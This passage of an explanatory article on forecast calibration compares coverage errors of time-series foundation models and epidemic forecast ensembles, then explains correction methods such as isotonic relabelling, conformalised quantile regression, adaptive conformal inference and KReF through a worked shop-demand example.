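| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| Average of 14 models | 6.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |

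The average error was 40% higher when each lead was measured separately. At the worst lead, the error averaged 15 to 24 points, depending on the model. By the study's estimate, noise explains about half of the average conditioning gap, the difference between the last two columns. The rest appears to be real. Coverage differed significantly between leads in 82% of the pairs of a model and a dataset with at least two series, and the conditioning gap was significant in 65%. By chance alone, each figure would be about 5%.

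Sundial was severely overconfident. Its nominal 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes. It forecasts by sampling trajectories, and increasing the number of samples from 100 to 500 changed its errors by less than 0.2 points, so a shortage of samples was not the reason. Roughly 16% of outcomes fell below Sundial's 1% quantile, and roughly 14% fell below Chronos-T5-Small's. Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 were off by an average of 1 point at that level, which still matters because it could mean that outcomes fall below the quantile twice as often as stated.

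Even when a model's pooled error was smaller, particular forecasts could be badly calibrated. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, as described earlier, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile (26% when ranked separately at each lead). When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle's roads, 29% of traffic speeds were above its 90% quantile. In both cases, the model predicted more extreme conditions than usually followed.

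All seven of the study's case studies, which cover seven different models, have the same pattern of overly extreme forecasts. They show that this error occurs in many models, but not that it is the most common kind, because the study chose cases with significant conditioning gaps and its estimator largely misses the opposite pattern.

Longer horizons made calibration worse. On the 21 configurations with three forecast lengths, the pooled error rose from 5.6 points for forecasts with an average length of 49 steps to 9.7 points for those with an average length of 737. The lead-by-lead error nearly doubled, from 7.3 to 14.4 points.

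### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement disappears in a comparison of the two models that both studies tested in the same version.

| Average error, in points | Chronos-Bolt-Base | TiRex |
|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues, five datasets without patents | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Adler and colleagues, all six datasets | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| November 2026 study, pooled | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| November 2026 study, lead by lead | 8.0 | 8.0 |
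| November 2026 study, quantile-conditioned | 12.0 | 11.6 |

Adler and colleagues treat patents as an exception. Without patents, the gaps are about 3 points, and including them nearly doubles the average. The November 2026 study averages over all 55 of its configurations, including hard cases such as a spare-parts dataset whose many zeros inflate coverage errors.

The later study's average pooled error of 6.9 points also depends on its choice of models. It includes Sundial and two versions of Chronos-T5, which Adler and colleagues did not test. Without those three, the average would be 5.6 points.

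Differences in pooling explain less than the stricter measures do. Adler and colleagues calculate the gap for each series across all its leads and then average over the series, so errors on different series can't cancel. They can cancel in the later study's pooled error, which should make its figures lower, other things being equal. Under the stricter measures, TiRex's error rises from 5 points to 8 when each lead has to be calibrated, and to almost 12 when high and low forecasts also have to be calibrated separately.

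The two studies also judge the models against different standards. Adler and colleagues compare them with ARIMA and N-BEATS, and loosely treat gaps below 5 points as much better than gaps above 15. The November 2026 study has no such baselines and measures how far each model is from perfect calibration. A model can be better than the available alternatives and still have the wrong coverage on Friday evenings. When Adler and colleagues applied their measures to part of GIFT-Eval, leaving out series with fewer than 768 values, the foundation models again had much smaller gaps than the baselines.

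The results agree that the leading models are too close to rank with confidence, and that the choice of dataset affects calibration more than the choice among those models. They also agree that calibration gets worse over long horizons, which is consistent with the overconfidence Adler and colleagues found in recursive forecasts. The form of a model's output is not enough by itself to judge how well calibrated the model is. Chronos-T5-Base and TabPFN-TS both output probabilities over bins, but Chronos-T5-Base had a pooled error of 10.2 points and TabPFN-TS had one of 6.3.

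Studies differ on whether foundation models are overconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest that these models avoid overconfidence because they train on pinball loss, unlike most models for images and text. Later results only partly support this explanation. Sundial and Chronos-T5 train on other losses and are overconfident, but the older Moirai models also train on a different loss and have pooled errors as low as TiRex's. Chronos-T5 feeds its own samples back one step at a time, so accumulated errors could also explain its overconfidence.

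A pooled coverage figure from a model's developers is a weak guarantee of good calibration. For example, the pooled coverage of *$t_0$* is exactly 50.0% at the median, but both of its central intervals cover slightly too few outcomes. There is even less evidence on wide intervals. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) notes that the foundation models it tests output only the quantile levels from 10% to 90%, so forecasters can check 80% intervals from these models but not 90% or 95% intervals.

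### Forecasts in real use

Epidemic forecasters publish 95% intervals before the outcomes are known. In the United States, about 30 teams submit weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines these into an ensemble by taking the median forecast at each quantile level. Frutos and colleagues scored this ensemble against the data available in July 2025.

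| Season | National, 50% interval | National, 95% interval | States, 50% interval | States, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

The 95% intervals covered less than 95% of outcomes in all three seasons, both nationally and for the states. That repeated shortfall is more convincing than the national figure for 2024–25, which would be weak evidence alone. Coverage that season was 91.7% over 21 weeks with four forecasts each, or seven misses in 84 forecasts when about four would be expected. That gap is only 1.4 standard errors if the forecasts are independent, and their overlap makes the evidence weaker still.

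In 2024–25 the ensemble's 50% intervals contained more than 50% of outcomes, while its 95% intervals contained fewer than 95%, so it would look underconfident or overconfident to someone who checked only one of them. A mixture of calm and volatile weeks could produce this pattern, much like the shop's occasional wild day, and the rapid changes that season fit this explanation. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) also reports that forecasts became less accurate during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season.

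Giving more weight to teams with good recent scores would have improved the coverage of the outer intervals. For the states in 2024–25, the 95% intervals from six weighted versions of the ensemble contained between 93.4% and 94.9% of observed values. However, Frutos and colleagues calculated these versions afterwards, and no single weighting method was best in all three seasons.

Intervals in other operational forecasts are often, but not always, too narrow. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a review by a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that most teams' 95% intervals for US influenza were too narrow in 2024–25. Those for COVID-19 were somewhat better but still tended to be too narrow. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), which covers 26 European countries over two winters, describes the ensemble's intervals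 as reliable but generally tending to be too narrow, more so in some countries. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, judge the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts of hospital admissions up to 14 days ahead to have been well calibrated.

New Zealand's forecasts erred in the opposite direction. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates 20 weekly rounds of forecasts from 2025, each covering the next 28 days. The 95% intervals contained 99.6% of daily influenza admissions and 98.2% of admissions for RSV, another respiratory virus. For influenza, that is about two misses in 560 forecast days, whereas a calibrated 95% interval would average 28, though the paper describes the coverage as good. Because the forecasts overlap,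 one quiet season could account for some of this difference. The influenza intervals were still probably too wide, and a hospital that staffed for their upper limits would have had many idle beds.

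## Correcting miscalibrated quantiles

If the shop's 90% quantile covers only 84% of outcomes and the gap probably isn't due to chance, the shop can retrain its model or correct the model's output. Correcting the output is called recalibration. It uses past forecasts and outcomes to adjust new forecasts without changing the model. Recalibration suits foundation models, which are large and which most users run without further training.

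### Relabelling the levels

The simplest correction is to find the reported level whose quantiles covered 90% of past outcomes and use the quantile at that level as the new 90% quantile. Suppose the shop's 90% quantile covered 84 of the last 100 outcomes and its 95% quantile covered 92. By linear interpolation, coverage reaches 90% three quarters of the way from the 90% level to the 95% level, at 93.75%. If the model's 90% and 95% quantiles for Thursday are 130 and 142, the corrected 90% quantile is 130 + 0.75 × 12 = 139.

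Repeating this for every level τ gives a map g, and the corrected τ-quantile is Q(g(τ)). Here g(0.9) = 0.9375. Coverage never falls as the level rises, so g never decreases and the quantiles stay in order. The shop could instead keep the values and relabel them, so that 130 becomes the 84% quantile.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compares four ways of estimating the map, including isotonic recalibration, which uses the observed coverage at each level, and Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve. All four gave similar results at the levels used for fitting because they estimate the same coverage curve, but they differed beyond those levels. When maps fitted on levels from 10% to 90% were applied to the 1% quantile, the coverage error was 10.3 points with isotonic recalibration, 3.9 with Platt scaling and 7.7 with no correction.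 The isotonic map is flat outside the fitted range, so it treats the 1% quantile like the 10% quantile. Including tail levels in the fit reduced the error of isotonic recalibration to 1.9 points.

Relabelling also works only if the model reports a quantile with the desired coverage. If the model's highest quantile is its 90% quantile and that covers 84% of outcomes, none of its reported quantiles reaches 90% coverage.

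### One map for all leads

In the earlier two-lead example, the 90% quantile covered 98% of outcomes at lead 1 and 82% at lead 2. Pooled coverage is already 90%, so a map fitted to the pooled data would leave the quantile unchanged, and coverage at each lead would still be off by 8 points.

A different map could reduce that error, but the same study proves that any single map for all leads leaves a lead-by-lead error of at least half the horizon gap, the part of the error that pooling hides. The gap here is 8 points, so the average error would still be at least 4 points.

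The proof uses the fact that one map moves both leads in the same direction. If the map selects a higher quantile, lead 1 still covers at least 98%, which is 8 points too much, so the average error is at least 4 points even if lead 2 becomes exactly right. If the map selects a lower quantile, lead 2 covers at most 82%, 8 points too little, so the average error is again at least 4 points.

The average error could reach the limit of 4 points only if coverage at lead 1 stayed at 98% while coverage at lead 2 rose to 90%. If demand is normally distributed and the medians are right, raising coverage at lead 2 to 90% also raises it at lead 1 to 99.8%, and the smallest possible average error is 4.9 points. Separate maps for each lead avoid this problem, but with seven leads, each map is fitted to only a seventh of the data.

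Relabelling can also increase the quantile-conditioned error. The study constructs a case in which every map that removes the pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error by almost 50 points. Before relabelling, two kinds of day have the same forecast median, so their opposite coverage errors cancel. After relabelling, their medians differ and the errors no longer cancel.

### Relabelling on real forecasts

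The study applied isotonic recalibration to 14 foundation models on 42 dataset configurations. For most series, it fitted the map on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest. It then repeated the test with the 20% chosen at random.

| Calibration error | Change, map fitted on earlier forecasts | Change, map fitted on random forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −37% | −67% |
| Lead-by-lead | −19% | −35% |
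| Quantile-conditioned | −15% | −24% |

The first column better indicates how the map would perform in real use. A random selection includes forecasts from the same weeks as the test forecasts, so the map can be fitted to conditions that a forecaster would not yet have seen.

The improvement was also uneven. Relabelling reduced lead-by-lead error in only 62% of model-dataset pairs. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, which had the largest initial errors, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

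Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic speeds covered 77% of outcomes. Relabelling replaced the ends of those intervals with the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, which raised coverage to 91%. But Moirai-Small's errors on hourly Seattle speeds had opposite signs at different hours, as described earlier, and relabelling raised its lead-by-lead error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

### Conformalised quantile regression

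Relabelling moves a quantile further when the forecast is more spread out. If the model's 90% and 95% quantiles were 4 units apart instead of 12, the map above would add 3 units instead of 9. Conformalised quantile regression moves every interval by the same number of units. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, introduced it as a correction for any model that outputs quantiles. For an interval meant to miss a share α of outcomes, it works like this:

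1. Collect n past forecasts of days that the model was not trained on.
2. For each one, compute the signed miss, max(lower end − outcome, outcome − upper end). It is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval. If the outcome fell inside, it is minus the distance to the nearer end.
3. Sort the signed misses and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that amount.

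Suppose the shop has 19 past 90% intervals with these signed misses:

−31, −28, −25, −22, −20, −18, −15, −13, −11, −9, −8, −6, −4, −3, −1, 2, 5, 9, 16.

Four of the 19 misses are positive, so the intervals covered 15 of 19 outcomes, or 79%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest miss is 9, so the shop moves both ends of each new interval outwards by 9 units. If the model's interval for Thursday runs from 73 to 142, the corrected interval runs from 64 to 151. If the 18th smallest miss had been −4, the shop would have moved both ends inwards by 4 units.

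The rank argument used for past errors also applies here, so the next signed miss is at or below the 18th value with probability 18/20. For any n, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold however bad the model is, but a bad model's intervals will be wide. The guarantee is an average over the lists the shop might have collected, as with any empirical quantile.

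Moving both ends by the same amount can leave too many misses on one side. To control each side, the shop can keep a separate list of misses for each end and allow 5% of outcomes beyond that end. With 19 cases, this means using the largest miss on each list. Separate lists make the intervals somewhat wider. In tests by Romano and colleagues, they increased the average width of neural network intervals from 1.40 to 1.58, with about the same coverage. A shop that only needs a 90% quantile for its stock order can keep one list of demand minus forecast quantile and use the 18th smallest of the 19 values.

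Those tests used 11 datasets, split at random into training and test cases, and 90% intervals.

| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile neural network | 88.5% | 90.1% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Quantile random forest | 92.6% | 90.3% | 2.23 | 1.41 |

The neural network's intervals became narrower even though their coverage rose, which simply widening them could not achieve. For the corrected versions, Romano and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels the models were trained to predict, which probably explains part of the gain. Intervals of constant width around a neural network's point forecasts averaged 2.16 in width, so letting the width vary with the inputs mattered more than the tuning.

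### Why time series strain the guarantee

The rank argument requires the past signed misses and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Random splits ensure this, but it is not guaranteed when forecasting the future. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) list dependence between successive errors, changes in their distribution, and repeated refitting of the model as reasons exchangeability can fail.

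Suppose the shop's forecast errors are normal and centred on zero, and their standard deviation rises from 20 to 30. A 90% interval corrected using the old errors extends 33 units on each side and now covers only 73% of outcomes. If the list holds the latest 100 days of errors, most of them will still predate the change after six weeks.

The shop can give recent forecast errors more weight. If the errors are not exchangeable, coverage can still fall short of the target by an unknown amount that depends on how much their distribution has changed. Heavier weighting also means the estimate effectively uses fewer cases.

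The guarantee also holds for only one lead at a time. To build a band around the whole path, *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) scales the errors at each lead by a rolling average of that lead's squared errors, reduces each path of scaled errors to a single score, and calibrates that score.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach gives up exchangeability and adjusts the interval after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α in the position rule with a working rate α_t, which they update by

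α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval. A hit instead raises it from 10% to 10.05%. Nine hits offset one miss, so the working rate settles only when about one outcome in ten is a miss.

For any sequence of outcomes, however the distribution changes, the observed miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

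(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound needs no assumptions about the data, but it can be loose. With γ = 0.005 and 1,000 days, it allows a difference of 18 percentage points. With γ = 0.05 it allows 1.9 points, but each miss then lowers the working rate by 4.5 points, and the intervals swing between wide and narrow.

The bound also doesn't apply to any particular day. A forecaster who issued an infinitely wide interval nine days in ten and an empty one on the tenth would still have the right miss rate. The method can produce such intervals, because a working rate below 0 gives an infinite interval and a rate above 1 gives an empty one. The shop should therefore check interval widths and scores as well as coverage.

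Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed rate, coverage for four of the stocks moved far from 90% for long periods. One of these was Fannie Mae, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the forecaster doesn't know. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves a bound for a later version of the method that adapts to the pace of change without needing that pace specified in advance.

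### Late feedback at long leads

The shop learns the result of a lead-7 forecast a week after issuing it. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that if each result updates the working rate for the forecast issued when that result arrives, the method splits into as many separate sequences as there are steps of delay. At lead 7, the shop has one sequence for each day of the week, and each changes only once a week.

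This weakens the bound. With γ = 0.05 and 1,000 days, the largest possible difference from the target miss rate grows from 1.9 percentage points at lead 1 to 13.3 at lead 7. The quantiles also adjust more slowly after a change. If demand becomes more volatile on a Tuesday, the forecasts for the next seven days are already out, and each weekday's sequence then takes one step per week.

The shop could instead keep a single working rate for lead 7 and update it every evening with the newest result. The rate would react faster but could overshoot, because a week of misses would keep widening the intervals before the shop saw any result from a widened one. Wang and Girolimetto note that this version has no established long-run guarantee. They describe two alternatives that have one, under conditions that include bounded errors. Both adjust the interval's ends directly instead of the miss rate,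 and one also predicts part of the next error from the overlap between successive forecasts.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by a memory length, the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 0.37. If the correlation between consecutive days' errors is 0.95, the memory length is 19.5 days, and errors a week apart still have a correlation of 0.70. If the day-to-day correlation is 0.6, the memory length is two days, and the correlation after a week is 0.03. A forecaster can then still use week-old feedback to detect that intervals have been too narrow all year, but it is almost useless for predicting the next error.

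In their simulations, this ratio explained interval scores well when the errors were correlated, but less well when only the volatility persisted or when the series switched between regimes.

### Errors of similar forecasts

The most recent errors may also come from conditions unlike the current ones. If the December busy season started yesterday, last December's errors could be more useful than last week's. KReF first builds quantiles from similar past trajectories, then corrects them using errors from similar past conditions.

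This stage uses the stored errors of past forecast quantiles, each equal to outcome minus quantile. To correct a new quantile at level τ, Zhang and Su proceed as follows:

1. Find the 256 most similar past forecasts at nearby leads. Similarity depends on the lowest forecast quantile, the distance from there to the highest one, and how variable the recent values were.
2. Form the distribution of their errors at level τ, giving closer matches more weight.
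3. Mix it in equal parts with the distribution of all stored errors at that level.
4. Add the τ-quantile of the mixture to the forecast quantile, then put any crossed quantiles back in order.

If a 90% quantile forecast is right, 90% of its errors are at or below zero, so the 90% quantile of the errors is zero and so is the correction. Suppose instead that the 90% quantile of the errors is 8 units among the similar forecasts and 2 units among all stored forecasts. The mixture's 90% quantile lies between these. If it is 5, the shop would raise Thursday's forecast from 130 to 135.

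Mixing errors from similar forecasts with errors from all stored forecasts reduces noise but includes less relevant errors. On eight tasks, the coverage error at the 90% level was 2.2 points using similar forecasts alone, 1.9 using all stored forecasts alone, and 1.0 using the mixture. But similar forecasts alone had better interval scores than the mixture in 16 of 24 comparisons.

Zhang and Su also simulated a series that switches to a state twice as volatile. Over the next 384 forecasts, the expected interval score of adaptive conformal inference was 4.2 with a delay of one step and 6.1 with a delay of 96 steps. A method using 99 past outcomes from the volatile state scored 3.8 at every delay. The simulation favours the second method because the forecaster can see the current state and has past records of it. In practice, KReF is not assured of either condition, and it has no general guarantee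 of coverage.

### Coverage against interval score

Zhang and Su tested KReF on seven datasets, covering electricity, weather and exchange rates, at horizons of 96 and 720 steps. The table gives results for 90% intervals. The two conformal methods built their intervals around KReF's point forecasts. PatchTST is a neural network that Zhang and Su trained on each dataset with pinball loss.

| Method | Average coverage error | Interval score |
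|---|---|---|
| KReF, fixed settings | 1.26 points | 3.09 |
| KReF, settings chosen by interval score | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.29 | 3.89 |
| Conformal intervals with a fixed miss rate | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| PatchTST, uncorrected | 4.66 | 2.48 |

PatchTST had the best interval score and the worst coverage. Its forecasts were more informative, which outweighed the penalty for intervals that were too narrow. That penalty is small. For normally distributed demand, an interval that covers 85.5% of outcomes instead of 90% has an expected interval score only 2% worse than the correct interval's, even though it misses 45% more often than it should.

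In a separate transfer test on nine tasks, Zhang and Su applied several corrections to the same forecasts from PatchTST, the better model.

| Correction to PatchTST | Average coverage error at 90% | Interval score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54 points | 2.38 |
| KReF's second stage | 1.48 | 2.40 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.54 | 2.61 |

KReF's correction removed two thirds of the coverage error. Averaged over the 50%, 80% and 90% intervals, the interval score got 0.4% worse. A perfect correction would have improved the score only slightly, and noise in the estimated corrections can easily cancel so small a gain. Adaptive conformal inference achieved almost the same coverage with a clearly worse score.

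Whether pinball loss or coverage matters more depends on the decision. A shop that loses $9 on each missing unit and $1 on each surplus one should choose the 90% quantile forecast with the lower pinball loss, because that loss is proportional to its costs. A supplier whose contract requires it to meet demand in full on 90% of days needs 90% coverage, even if the pinball loss is slightly higher.

No correction fixed the calibration of the exchange-rate forecasts at leads from 541 to 720. KReF's second stage raised coverage of the 90% intervals from 67% to 83%. Adaptive conformal inference reached 84%, but with intervals almost twice as wide.

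### Choosing a correction

The checks described earlier show what kind of error a forecast makes, and this narrows the choice.

| Error found | Correction to try first |
|---|---|
| Similar coverage error at every lead | One relabelling map |
| Coverage differs between leads | A separate map or conformal adjustment for each lead |
| Most misses on one side | Conformal adjustment of each end separately |
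| Wrong coverage on weekends or another known group | A separate list of errors for that group |
| High and low forecasts wrong in opposite directions | Errors of similar past forecasts |
| Coverage drifts over months | Adaptive conformal inference |

The amount of data limits how finely the shop can divide its records. With independent cases, true coverage after a conformal adjustment at the 90% level has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points with 19 cases, 3 with 99 and 1 with 899. If the original forecast is off by only 2 points, an adjustment based on 99 cases will probably do more harm than good. Overlapping forecasts at long leads increase this variation. A shop with few records per lead can group neighbouring leads, as KReF does, or pool products after scaling their errors.

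Delayed feedback matters most when errors come and go. If the forecast has been too narrow all year, week-old feedback works nearly as well as yesterday's. If conditions usually change again before the feedback arrives, adaptive conformal inference will keep correcting for conditions that have passed. Errors from earlier spells of the same conditions are then a better basis for correction, provided the shop has records of them and can recognise the conditions when it issues the forecast.

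The shop should fit its chosen correction on earlier forecasts, then compare the corrected and uncorrected versions of later forecasts at each lead time. If coverage improves but the interval score gets clearly worse, the correction is probably widening the intervals on the wrong days.
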